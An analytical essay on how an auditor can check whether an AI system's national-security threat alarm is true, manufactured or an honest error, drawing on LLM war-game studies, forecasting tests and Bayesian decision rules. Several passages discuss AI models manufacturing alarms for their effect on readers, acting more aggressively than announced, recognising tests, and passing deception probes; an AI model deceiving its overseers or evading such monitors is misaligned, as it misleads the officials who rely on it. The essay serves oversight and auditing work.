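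Specialists in nuclear safety start from the false alarms of 1979 to 1983 and reach the opposite conclusion. Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that accidents are bound to happen in organisations as complex as those that run nuclear weapons, however careful their members are. William Perry, a former US defence secretary, and Tom Collina argued in *The Button* (2020) that the United States should give up launch on warning, because a president is more likely to face a false alarm than a Soviet-style surprise attack, and could retaliate later if the attack proved real. This argument is hard to rebut when a country has submarines at sea.

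Most of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different responses in mind. Grabo and Copple want leaders to prepare, while Perry and Collina want them not to launch nuclear weapons. An official can agree with all four by taking cheap, reversible measures early and requiring near certainty before a nuclear launch. The cost ratio is far above one for those measures and far below one for a launch.

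Raising the alert level of nuclear forces is harder to classify. It can protect them from a surprise attack, and officials can reverse it, but it may convince a frightened adversary that an attack is coming. During Able Archer, Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs that Soviet aircraft had gone on alert but advised against raising the American alert in response. By the standards of the warning tradition, he was ignoring real evidence of a threat, and a Soviet attack would have caught American aircraft on the ground. The 1990 study credited the officers involved with acting correctly, but on instinct, because nobody had told them how frightened Soviet leaders might be.

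## What can be learned about the AI and its alarm

An auditor can test an AI in ways that were impossible with the KGB's officers in London. The auditor can give the same model the same documents a hundred times, change one word between readings, and compare the results. Researchers have also tested many models in simulated crises, so the auditor starts with some idea of how such systems behave.

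### How readily models escalate

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model forecast its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. No model chose any of the eight that conceded something to the other side.

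Press accounts differ on whether 95% of the games involved nuclear threats or nuclear use, and the paper gives the figure for both. Payne reports in one passage that both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, and in another that 95% of games involved "tactical nuclear use", which Payne defines as any action scoring 450 or more on a scale that runs to 1,000. But the options at 850 and 950 are threats to attack cities, so a model that jumped straight to 850 would count as having used nuclear weapons without firing one. The share of games with actual use may therefore be somewhat below 95%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action, and a random accident built into the simulation raised it to the maximum.

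GPT-5.2 reached 450 in all of its games with a deadline, but in only 17% of its games without one. Payne concedes that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not fully explain the difference. Still, anyone who had tested the model only without deadlines would have thought it restrained.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models single questions instead of having them play long games. In 76 crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model, and nuclear use alone in under 2%. The scenarios have no correct answers, and no human experts answered them for comparison, so nobody can say whether 23% is too high.

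The benchmark is more useful to an auditor as a measure of consistency. Each model answered every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An AI that raised an alarm once might not have raised it on a second run, so the auditor should rerun the question before trying anything more elaborate.

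Small changes in the set-up also affect how much a model escalates. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) ran a 14-day war game in which one small model, Mistral-7B, played eight nations. Lowering the model's "temperature", which controls how random its output is, from 1 to 0.01 reduced its average escalation score by 48%. Telling it instead to think about de-escalation before acting reduced the score by 57%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature.

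That conclusion rests on only one model and ten runs per setting. If one added instruction can halve escalation, another could presumably raise it. Jensen and colleagues found some evidence of this. When they added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike, three of the eight models chose nuclear options 4 to 8 percentage points more often. An auditor should therefore ask for the exact instructions and settings behind an alarm. A lower escalation score doesn't mean better judgement, since a model told to look for de-escalation might also play down a real attack.

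### Escalating and overstating are different

An auditor of threat warnings needs to know whether a model exaggerates danger, and most of the war-game results do not measure this. The decision to escalate in a game is weak evidence of exaggeration, because a model could judge the danger accurately and still recommend a strike, or exaggerate it and recommend talks.

In Payne's games, the models forecast their opponents' actions. On average, Gemini expected its opponents to act 55 points more aggressively than they did, GPT-5.2 expected them to act 43 points less aggressively, and Claude was nearly unbiased, at 6 points too high. The steps on the scale are uneven, so how much a 55-point error matters depends on where it falls. It is the distance from a ground offensive to announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, but only about half the distance between the two threats at 850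 and 950. Because the forecasts were private, Gemini had no reader to frighten by exaggerating, so its bias looks like honest error.

A proper test of overstatement would give a model the files that analysts had before many past events, most of which came to nothing, and compare its probabilities with the outcomes. The events would have to come after the model's training, or it might remember them. To test whether the model raises alarms for their effect on the reader, researchers could give it the same evidence each time but tell it in some runs that a president will act on its assessment and in others that a clerk will file it. If it does, its level of alarm should differ between the two.

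Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, did something like the first half of this. Nemkova asked two models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, to predict whether deaths from fighting in a country would exceed 130% of their recent level over a 30-day period. The test covered 660 cases in 22 countries, grouped by how many English-language news articles each country gets per violent event. Nemkova compared the models with a simple statistical formula that used recent violence but not the country's identity.

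The published scores give the number of alarms in each group, so readers can calculate how much an alarm should change the odds of escalation.

| Countries | Forecaster | Alarms before escalation | Alarms before quiet periods | An alarm multiplies the odds of escalation by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little covered | Llama | 53 of 53 | 157 of 157 | 1.0 |
| | GPT-4o | 32 of 53 | 113 of 157 | 0.8 |
| | Formula | 34 of 53 | 83 of 157 | 1.2 |
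| Moderately covered | Llama | 55 of 74 | 156 of 256 | 1.2 |
| | GPT-4o | 36 of 74 | 92 of 256 | 1.4 |
| | Formula | 39 of 74 | 78 of 256 | 1.7 |

In the little-covered countries, which include Myanmar, Yemen and South Sudan, Llama predicted escalation every time, so its alarms gave no indication of whether escalation was coming. In the most heavily covered countries, GPT-4o missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. Whether a model over-warns or under-warns can therefore depend on the country.

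Both models seem to have raised false alarms because they associated some country names with war and others with peace. Nothing suggests that the alarms were intended to frighten anyone.

Both models are well behind the best ones now available, and in this test they saw only a country's name and the dates. Nemkova also tried adding three months of event counts, and reports that this made Llama worse in the little-covered countries. Llama did score worse on a measure that heavily penalises missed escalations, since it missed more of them, but its alarms now carried some information. It gave alarms before 21 of the 53 escalations and 49 of the 157 quiet periods, so an alarm multiplied the odds of escalation by 1.3 instead of 1. GPT-4o's alarms in those countries became even less informative.

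### Why good writing and official format carry no weight

A reader may find an alarm credible because it is well argued. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

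If an AI can write persuasively whether or not it has a good case, an auditor cannot use persuasiveness to distinguish a manufactured alarm from a true warning. Suppose that 90% of manufactured alarms and 90% of true warnings read convincingly. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9, or 1, so an auditor who started with a 20% probability that the alarm was manufactured should stay at 20%. The study did not test intelligence officers or threat assessments, so the real ratio could be a little above or below 1, but there is no good reason to assume that convincing writing makes an alarm more likely to be true.

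Official format used to be weak evidence that trained people had drafted and checked a report. A chatbot can now produce that format, as one did for the report on the Chinese ship, so the format carries no weight unless the auditor can confirm that someone checked the report.

An argument can still be useful if it leads the auditor to a document worth reading, which then serves as the evidence. As one precaution, a colleague can reduce the assessment to a list of claims and sources, so the auditor can work from it without reading the prose.

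### Six checks on an alarm

| Check | Manufactured alarm | True warning | Honest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace claims to sources | Sources are weaker than claimed, or selected to alarm | Sources support the main claims | A particular claim fails because of a mistake |
| Remove repeated reports | Much of the support may disappear | Some independent support remains, perhaps from one good source | Support may disappear if the AI missed the repetition |
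| Change the country or language | Alarm may follow the name of one rival, or persist whatever the facts | The reading of the documents stays much the same | The mistake may persist, or vanish if it came from an association with a name |
| Ask a separately built model | It finds less danger in the same documents | It finds a similar danger | It may catch the mistake or repeat it |
| Score past forecasts | Past alarms were nearly as common before quiet periods as before trouble | Past alarms were more common before trouble | The record contains mistakes, possibly all of one kind |
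| Test for deception | Signs that the model is misrepresenting what it has found | No such signs | No such signs, because the model is not trying to mislead |

Each entry describes what usually happens. A result's likelihood ratio determines how much it should change the auditor's belief. Researchers have published hit and false-alarm rates for some deception tests, but the ratios below for tracing, swapping names and asking a second model are invented to show the method. An agency would have to measure its own ratios on alarms of known origin.

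### Tracing claims to their sources

The auditor finds the original intercept, image or document behind each factual claim and uses that instead of the AI's summary or translation.

The direction of mistakes matters as much as their number. Suppose the auditor finds five discrepancies, and all five make the danger look greater. If small slips in a true warning are equally likely to go either way, all five would exaggerate the danger about 3% of the time. If a system that aims to alarm has a 95% chance of slanting each discrepancy that way, all five would do so 77% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 25, which would raise a 20% probability that the warning was manufactured to 86%.

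This calculation treats the five slips as separate. If they all come from one word the AI mistranslated, they count as one slip, with a likelihood ratio of about 2, and the probability rises only to 32%.

Tracing fails when every citation is accurate but the AI has left out the reassuring evidence. To check for this, someone other than the AI should draw a random sample from all the documents it searched. If the sample is mostly reassuring and the assessment mentions none of that evidence, the selection may be slanted. This isn't proof, because a real warning may rest on one alarming document among thousands of routine ones. In 1973, for example, Ashraf Marwan's message was better evidence of Egypt's intentions than all of its announcements about exercises.

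### Removing reports that repeat one another

Three reports may all come from the same informant. An AI that counts them as three sources will overestimate the evidence for its warning, and so will a leader who reads its list of references. The auditor has to trace each report to its origin and count each origin once.

Suppose the base rate of an attack is 5%, and each report triples the odds of an attack. Three independent reports would multiply the odds by 27 and raise the probability to 59%. If all three came from one informant, the odds would only triple, and the probability would be 14%.

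Checking whether the AI's evidence repeats a single report changes the estimate of the danger more than the estimate of whether the AI manufactured the alarm. Human analysts also mistake copies of one report for independent confirmation without meaning to alarm anyone. Some repetition is therefore only slightly more likely if the AI manufactured the alarm than if it did not, which means a likelihood ratio not far above 1. It would be more suspicious if the AI had described the copies as independent confirmation after seeing that they shared a source.

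Agencies often hide their sources' identities even from each other, which can make it impossible to tell from the text whether two reports repeat the same source. An AI may also find another AI's report in a database, in official format, and cite it as confirmation. An auditor who sees two reports agree should therefore check whether a person or instrument outside the system produced at least one of them.

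### Changing the country or the language

An auditor can change the names of the countries, leave every other fact the same and run the assessment again. If the AI calls the same troop movement an exercise for one country and a mobilisation for another, its assessment depends partly on the country's name.

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 5,600 pairs of questions about imaginary violations of international law, swapping the aggressor and the target within each pair. Another AI model scored each pair of answers from 0 to 15 for how unevenly they treated the two countries. All seven models were less even-handed about countries in conflict or tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, than about fictional countries or peaceful pairs such as France and Germany.

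The study also shows why the check needs a baseline. When Abboud and colleagues reworded the opening sentence of some questions but kept the same countries, the answers still varied a good deal. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points to that variation for countries in conflict or tension, and 0.57 points for the others. Without that baseline, an auditor would blame the country's name for differences that any rewording might have caused.

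Even a difference well above the baseline is weak evidence that an alarm was manufactured, since all seven models showed such a difference and nobody had set them up to raise alarms. Suppose a swap noticeably changes the assessment for 90% of manufactured alarms and 60% of true warnings. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so seeing a noticeable change raises the auditor's probability that the alarm was manufactured from 20% to 27%.

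Some differences are also reasonable. Jensen and colleagues found that models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States, and they note that states have different nuclear policies. Threat assessments can also reasonably depend on the country, because troops near a border mean more if their government has invaded that neighbour before. The auditor should therefore compare how the AI reads particular documents before and after the swap, and expect its overall estimate of danger to change.

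Changing the language raises similar problems. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country in a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English and in none of 30 runs in Japanese. Gemini Pro 3.1 recommended one in 53% of runs in English, 13% in Japanese, and 100% in French and Portuguese. Five models showed no language effect, and four of those recommended a launch nearly every time in any language.

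The language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question. Touchent tested this by telling Claude Sonnet which language to think in.

| Language of the question | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Japanese | 80% launched | 7% launched |

An auditor who only translates the question may therefore see little change and wrongly conclude that language makes no difference. The instruction to reason in a particular language also has its own effect. In the English runs, Claude launched 40% of the time without the instruction and 93% of the time when told to reason in English. A fair comparison between languages therefore uses runs that both contain the instruction.

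These were decisions to launch, not assessments of a threat, and nobody has shown that alarms would shift as much. But if an AI's alarm disappears in Japanese, the auditor learns that it is fragile. The English version could overstate the threat, or the Japanese version could understate it.

### Asking a separately built model

A second model, from a different developer, reads the same documents and makes its own assessment. It should not see the first model's summary, because any slant in the summary would carry over. Suppose trials show that the second model finds no serious danger behind 70% of manufactured alarms and 35% of true warnings. If it disagrees with the first model's warning, the likelihood ratio is 2, and the probability that the alarm was manufactured rises from 20% to 33%. If it agrees, that probability falls from 20% to 10%.

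Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they make the same mistakes. In Nemkova's results, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from little-covered countries, so it agreed with GPT-4o whenever GPT-4o predicted escalation there. They agreed on 145 alarms, and escalation followed 32 of them (22%), compared with 25% of all 210 cases. Escalation was therefore no more likely when both models predicted it, even though they came from different companies. In Lebanon they made the opposite mistake, and both missed all eight escalations.

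Models probably share faults like these because they learn from much the same text, so a model from a different developer may not give an independent opinion. Models that give similar answers on one subject can also differ on another. Jensen and colleagues found that DeepSeek and GLM gave the most similar answers on escalation but differed on arms control. An agency would therefore have to compare its models specifically on threat assessments.

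### Scoring past forecasts

An AI's record can show whether its alarms have tended to come before trouble, but whoever keeps the record has to choose the right score. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* scored models by the average distance between their probabilities and the outcomes, and notes that some models tend to answer 95% or 100%. Under that score, such answers can make a model look better than it is when they happen to be right.

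Scoring forecasts by their average distance from the outcome rewards exaggeration. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who honestly gives 70% will be off by 42 percentage points on average, while one who claims 100% will be off by only 30. Squaring each error before averaging, which gives the Brier score, corrects this. The honest forecaster then scores 0.21 and the exaggerator 0.30, and lower is better. An agency that scored its AI by average distance could prefer the more alarmist of two systems.

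A record can also show how often a model is right at a given level of stated confidence. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) compares models' probabilities with how often they were right, using data from Cameroon and Nigeria. The models were generally overconfident, and they were almost never right when their stated confidence was below 80%. With enough past cases, an auditor could convert an AI's "75% confident" into how often the AI has been right when it said that. The conversion would hold only for similar cases, since the relationship between confidence and accuracy differed between models and between the two countries.

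The check is weakest for alarms about major attacks, which are too rare to build up a record, and good behaviour in small matters may not carry over to large ones. In Payne's games, 84% of Claude's low-level actions matched what it had announced. In the middle of the escalation scale, where nuclear threats begin, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Claude was bluffing a rival rather than misinforming its own government, but an auditor should still hesitate to infer honesty about a nuclear threat from a clean record on border incidents. A record also goes out of date when the developer replaces the model.

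The AI's record mainly helps the auditor estimate how often its alarms are manufactured, so it belongs in the prior odds and should not count again as evidence against the alarm.

### Testing the model for deception

Researchers have shown that some models will mislead people in experiments that give them a reason to. They have also built tests to detect this behavior. Some tests check for contradictions between a model's answers to the same question in different settings, and others examine the model's internal activity while it writes.

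*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) describes a detector that monitors the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B. When set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations unrelated to deception, the detector caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers in the paper's experiments.

With the lower figure, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 95/1, or 95. If the auditor starts with a 20% probability of manufacture, the odds are 1 to 4. A positive result raises them to nearly 24 to 1, or 96%. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 5/99, or about 0.05, and lowers the probability from 20% to about 1%.

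The detector's false-alarm rate was measured on ordinary conversations, but an auditor needs to know how often it flags true warnings. True warnings about an enemy's secret preparations are full of talk about deception and threats, so they could easily set off the detector more often than ordinary conversations do. The table holds the hit rate at 95% and varies the share of true warnings flagged.

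| True warnings flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Probability of manufacture after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 96% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 70% |
| 20% | 4.75 | 54% |

With a discrediting threshold of 67%, the auditor should discredit the alarm in the first two rows and accept it in the third. With the 99% threshold from the call-up example, even the first row does not justify discrediting it. The hit rate could also be lower for alarms than in the experiments. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues themselves judge that the detector is not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

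Such tests look for a mismatch between what a model represents internally and what it outputs. But training could dispose a model to raise alarms for their effect without creating that mismatch, much as a person can exaggerate so habitually that they no longer notice. Such a model would pass the tests, so they are better at detecting lies than at ruling out this kind of habit.

The auditor also needs access to the model's internal workings, which a company may not give to a customer. The test has to resemble the real situation, too. GPT-5.2 behaved differently under a deadline, which suggests that a model could pass a test without time pressure and then behave differently in a crisis. Separately, a model might recognise that it is being tested.

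### Why several checks may be worth little more than one

Suppose three checks each flag 80% of manufactured alarms and 20% of true warnings, which gives each a likelihood ratio of 4. All three flag an alarm that the auditor had thought 20% likely to be manufactured. If the checks are independent, the auditor can multiply the ratios to get 64, and the probability that the alarm was manufactured rises to 94%. If they are the same check in three forms, the combined ratio is still 4, and the probability rises to 50%.

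Most real cases will fall between complete dependence and complete independence. Suppose the three checks share a cause and give the same result in half of all cases, and are independent in the other half. All three would then flag 65.6% of manufactured alarms and 10.4% of true warnings. The combined likelihood ratio is 6.3, and the probability that the alarm was manufactured is 61%. If the threshold for discrediting is 67%, an auditor who assumed the checks were independent would wrongly reject the alarm.

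Checks that seem independent can all fail for the same reason. If the auditor swaps the country names, asks a second model and traces the citations, but does all three with the documents that the first AI selected, a slanted selection can distort all three checks and make a manufactured alarm look true. A shared fault can also make an accurate alarm look exaggerated. If the auditor's copy of a key intercept is badly translated, tracing the citations and asking a second model to read the same copy will both suggest that the AI exaggerated.

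For each new check, the auditor should therefore ask how much more probable the result is if the alarm was manufactured than if it was not, given what the earlier checks found. If a second model nearly always objects when tracing has found a problem, its objection adds almost no evidence. A check that starts from different material adds more, as the satellites and radars did for the American officers in 1979.

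An agency can measure how much its checks' errors overlap by running all the checks on alarms of known origin and counting how often they fail together. If three independent checks each wrongly flagged 20% of true warnings, all three would be wrong on about two warnings out of 200. If a shared cause determined all three results half the time, all three would be wrong on about 21.

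## Holding an alarm while it is checked

If wrongly accepting an alarm carries a loss of 10 and wrongly discrediting one carries a loss of 5, the threshold for discrediting is a 33% probability that the alarm was manufactured. An auditor with only two verdicts must then accept an alarm at 32% and discredit one at 34%, despite nearly identical evidence. Either verdict has an expected loss of more than 3, and the discredited alarm is still nearly twice as likely to be true as manufactured. If a day of checking would settle the matter with a loss of 0.5, waiting a day is better than either verdict.

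### The rule for holding

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out when machines that read printed characters should withhold a decision. Chow (1957) gave weights to errors, correct readings and cases in which the machine declined to name a character. He called declining "rejection", but it corresponds to holding an alarm, not to discrediting it. He published the rule now known as Chow's rule in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class version. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and *c* for withholding a decision, the machine should withhold whenever the probability of the first class lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. At *c* = 0.2, it decides only when it is more than 80% sure.

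An audit needs a version in which the two mistakes have different costs. Let *k* be the cost of a hold, including staff time, delay and any precautions, and suppose for now that the check always finds the truth. Holding then costs *k* whether the alarm is true or manufactured. Accepting has an expected cost of *p* × A and discrediting one of (1 − *p*) × D, where *p* is the probability of manufacture. Holding is cheaper than both when

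**k/A < p < 1 − k/D.**

With A = 10, D = 5 and *k* = 0.5, the auditor should hold any alarm that is between 5% and 90% likely to be manufactured. Accepting requires more certainty than discrediting because wrongly accepting an alarm is the worse error here. The range narrows as the loss from holding an alarm grows.

| Cost of the hold (*k*) | Hold if the probability of manufacture is between |
|---|---|
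| 0.5 | 5% and 90% |
| 1 | 10% and 80% |
| 2 | 20% and 60% |
| 3 | 30% and 40% |
| 3.33 | The edges meet at 33% |

The band closes when *k* reaches A × D/(A + D), or about 3.3. Above that value, the auditor returns to two verdicts and the old threshold.

The auditor should count only losses from now on. If a check is unfinished after two days, the auditor should weigh the loss from waiting a third day against the loss from deciding now. An alarm can also leave the band without any new evidence if the loss from waiting rises. If its probability of manufacture is 15%, the auditor should hold it on Monday, when the loss from waiting is 1, and accept it on Thursday if that loss has risen to 2.

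Holding alarms can greatly reduce losses, but it takes a lot of work. In the earlier example of 1,000 alarms, 800 were true, 200 were manufactured, and the audit's evidence had a d′ of 2. With these penalties, the best audit with two verdicts loses about 865 units. If the auditor can also hold alarms at a penalty of 0.5 units each, the loss falls to about 325, but the auditor has to hold 478 of the 1,000. An agency with enough staff to check only about 100 should choose those closest to the discrediting threshold, where the average loss from a mistake is greatest. In this example, those are the alarms between 25% and 50%.

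*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which is impossible in practice. It proposes capping the share of each class on which the classifier may withhold a decision. An agency could likewise limit the share of true warnings it delays. The objection matters less when holding an alarm does little harm, because the auditor needs to know only which side of an edge the probability is on. An auditor who can only place the probability that an alarm is manufactured between 20% and 70% should still hold it if *k* is 0.5.

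### When the check can be wrong

Most checks do not establish for certain whether an alarm is true. Medical tests have the same limitation, and Pauker and Kassirer, who derived the two medical thresholds mentioned earlier, also worked out how those thresholds change when the test is imperfect. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that the calculation then includes the test's likelihood ratios as well as the benefits and harms.

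For an audit, let *h* be the share of manufactured alarms that the check catches and *f* the share of true warnings that it wrongly flags. If the auditor will follow the result, holding costs *k* plus the expected cost of the mistakes that remain, which is *p*(1 − *h*)A + (1 − *p*)*f*D. Comparing this with the cost of each immediate verdict gives the new edges:

**(k + fD)/(hA + fD) < p < ((1 − f)D − k)/((1 − f)D + (1 − h)A).**

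The table again uses A = 10 and D = 5.

| Manufactured alarms caught | True warnings flagged | Hold between, if *k* = 0.5 | Highest *k* worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 5% and 90% | 3.3 |
| 95% | 5% | 8% and 81% | 3.0 |
| 80% | 20% | 17% and 58% | 2.0 |
| 60% | 40% | 31% and 36% | 0.7 |

The weakest check is almost never worth waiting for, even when delay does this little harm. An agency that held every doubtful alarm while staff ran such checks would look careful but would mostly lose time.

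A check has value only if its result could change the verdict. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* makes this point about children with fever in Burkina Faso. Malaria can kill them and the treatment is fairly cheap, so without a test it makes sense to treat a feverish child on suspicion. A test is worth using only if a negative result would persuade the clinician not to treat.

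Suppose an auditor thinks an alarm is 5% likely to be manufactured and can run the check in the third row of the table. A flag would raise the probability only to 17%, still below the 33% threshold, so the auditor would accept the alarm whatever the result and the check has no value. If the auditor's initial estimate is 40%, discrediting the alarm without a check has an expected loss of 3, while following the check has an expected loss of 1.4. The check is then worth running if doing so adds no more than 1.6 to the expected loss.

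The probability that an alarm was manufactured does not show how much is left to learn about it. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, distinguish the probability that a judgment is true from analysts' confidence in reaching it. An auditor may give one alarm a 40% chance of being manufactured because nobody has opened its sources, and give another the same chance after reading everything and finding the evidence mixed. Only the first is worth holding, but officials who see just the 40% figure cannot tell the two apart. The auditor should therefore also report which checks remain and how far each could change the estimate.

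### Warning now or waiting for another signal

Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, study a similar choice. An analyst watching a crisis can warn a leader now, or wait for another signal and risk warning too late. Their model has four parts:

- The adversary's intentions and capabilities, which the model treats as fixed during the crisis.
- The probabilities that the crisis moves from one stage to another in each period.
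- The signals, with a probability that each source is reliable.
- The cost of a missed attack, the cost of an alert, and the lead time that each planned response needs.

After each signal, the analyst uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the possible stages, then projects them forward. The signal also changes the estimate of its source's reliability, so the analyst has to reweigh that source's earlier reports. An auditor could treat an AI as one of the sources. If one of its claims turned out to be false, its earlier warnings would lose some weight.

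The model then compares the expected cost of an alert now with the expected cost of an alert in each later period. If an alert now has the lowest expected cost, the analyst warns the leader. Otherwise the analyst waits for the next signal and repeats the calculation. An alert that leaves less than the necessary lead time counts as a missed attack. An alert that comes earlier than necessary brings no extra benefit, and the model's discounting of future costs gives the analyst a reason to wait.

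The published model is least realistic in assuming that the analyst knows and shares the leader's view of every cost. In Blum's earlier seminar abstract, *Revisiting Pearl Harbor with Probabilistic Early Warning*, the analyst was "not completely aware" of the leader's preferences.

### The Pearl Harbor illustration

Blum and Paté-Cornell try the model on the ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941. The US Navy expected an attack elsewhere. Its "war warning" of 27 November, reproduced in *Pearl Harbor Warnings* from OLLI at George Mason University, lists the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and possibly Borneo as likely targets.

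The illustration follows Japan's aircraft carriers in 12-hour steps across a map of the Pacific divided into triangles. On 26 November a US listening station reported that the carriers were near their home ports. It intercepted nothing from them after that, and naval intelligence took the silence to mean that they were still at home. Blum and Paté-Cornell treat the silence as a signal, with an 80% chance of occurring if the carriers were in home waters or on the open ocean out of range of any target, 50% if they were near most of the targets, and 20% if they were near Japan's Pacific island territories, where Americans were used to hearing a lot of radio traffic.

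Before the silence began, the model gave Manila Bay in the Philippines an 85.5% chance of being the carriers' target and Oahu 9.5%. Each silent period made Oahu a little more likely. Even on 6 December, the model put the chance of an attack on Oahu within a week at only 2.5%. An analyst who warned only of the most likely target would still have named Manila.

Yet under the model, an alert for Oahu is warranted on 2 December, when the chance of an attack there was too small to show on the chart. This is because the illustration sets the loss from an unexpected attack on Oahu at 1 and the loss from an alert at 0.00001, so the earlier formula gives a response threshold of about one in 100,000. The alert would have come five days before the attack, and it would have taken two days to put the fleet to sea and carry out other measures.

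This shows well that an unlikely danger can deserve a warning, but it is weak evidence that the method would have saved the fleet. Blum and Paté-Cornell found no record of how US commanders weighed the costs, and say that their figures rest only on "the authors' sense of history". In the model, the chance of an attack on Oahu within four days was about half a percent as of 5 December. That is 500 times the threshold if an alert costs 0.00001 times as much as the attack, but below the threshold if it costs a hundredth as much. An analyst would have needed to know which figure the commanders would accept to know whether to warn them.

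The choice of possible targets also benefits from hindsight. The list of Japanese objectives came from an Army study that did not mention Hawaii. Blum and Paté-Cornell added Oahu because they read warnings in other papers of the time that Japan might act "unpredictably" as a hint at an attack on the Pacific Fleet. Their reading may be right, but the model can raise an alert only for an attack that somebody has already thought of. It also cannot show that the starting probabilities are wrong.

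An auditor would also have to add a scenario in which no attack happens. The model assumes that an attack always comes eventually, so an alert can be premature but never false. That is reasonable for late 1941, when US officials thought war with Japan was inevitable, but a manufactured alarm may warn of an attack that never comes.

### Precautions during a hold

An alarm held for checking is still some evidence of danger. If fact-checking has removed the honest errors, an alarm that is 40% likely to be manufactured is 60% likely to be true. If there is also a 5% chance of danger when an alarm is manufactured, the total probability of danger is 62%. Leaders can compare that figure with their response threshold for each precaution while the check goes on.

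They should ask of each one whether they can undo it and whether the adversary will see it.

| | The adversary will probably not notice | The adversary will probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo** | Assigning more analysts, testing communications, drafting a call-up order | Putting ships to sea, dispersing aircraft, calling up reservists |
| **Hard to undo** | Contacting an agent whom the adversary may later catch, sharing a secret source with an ally | Publicly accusing the adversary, boarding a ship, striking first |

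The measures at the top left are the obvious first steps, and leaders can take most of them on a weak alarm. They also shorten later delays. For example, a call-up goes faster if the orders are already written.

Visible precautions can spoil the check. If a state disperses its aircraft because of an AI's alarm and its rival does the same in reply, the rival's move looks like confirmation. The AI may then cite that move in a second, stronger alarm. The auditor therefore needs a dated list of the state's own precautions, and should give less weight to any sign of danger that could be a reaction to one of them.

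Leaders sometimes want the adversary to notice their defensive movements. Seeing ships leave port may convince an attacker that surprise is no longer possible. If the alarm is false, privately telling the adversary that the movement is defensive may prevent a reaction, though a frightened rival might not believe it. The state has to choose between deterring an attack and reassuring a rival before it moves anything.

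### Numbers, words and the willingness to wait

The hold rule requires the auditor to state a probability, but a 2015 Defense Intelligence Agency memorandum told analysts not to express likelihood as a percentage. A common worry is that giving leaders a number could lead them to act on weak evidence.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, 2017) tested this with 407 national security officials, mostly US officers at about the rank of colonel. The officials read about imaginary decisions, such as whether to raid a compound in Syria where a terrorist group might be holding three American hostages. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be there, and others that there was a 65% chance. They then used seven-point scales to rate their support for the action and for waiting for more information.

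Among the 199 officials who considered only the raid, numbers lowered average support for acting from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11. The other 208 officials also considered a drone strike and aid to local forces. Numbers did not significantly change their overall support for acting, but did make them more willing to gather information. Among 1,458 members of the public, numbers lowered support for acting by 0.45 points.

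The experiments suggest that leaders who see a probability may be more willing to accept a hold, and they do not support the worry that numbers make leaders rash. They also do not show that this extra caution is wise. Friedman and colleagues note that acting on incomplete information is sometimes right, and if a warning of an imminent attack is true, waiting could be disastrous.

In a second experiment, the 208 officials and another sample of the public estimated the chances that various statements about foreign affairs were true. Those who answered in percentages gave more extreme answers than those who chose from seven phrases, and the officials' error scores were 14% worse. The effect came mainly from the weakest forecasters and was not significant in the better half of each sample.

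Overconfidence would make an auditor hold too few alarms. If the band for holding alarms runs from 5% to 90%, an auditor who writes 95% when the evidence supports 80% will discredit an alarm that needed checking. Training may help, as Friedman and colleagues cite work from a large forecasting project in which one-hour sessions markedly reduced such overconfidence.

### Proposals for checking AI-derived warnings

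*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several proposals for using AI to check missile warnings. A system could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, combine the result with data from other sensors, and look for odd readings that point to a broken instrument. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile.

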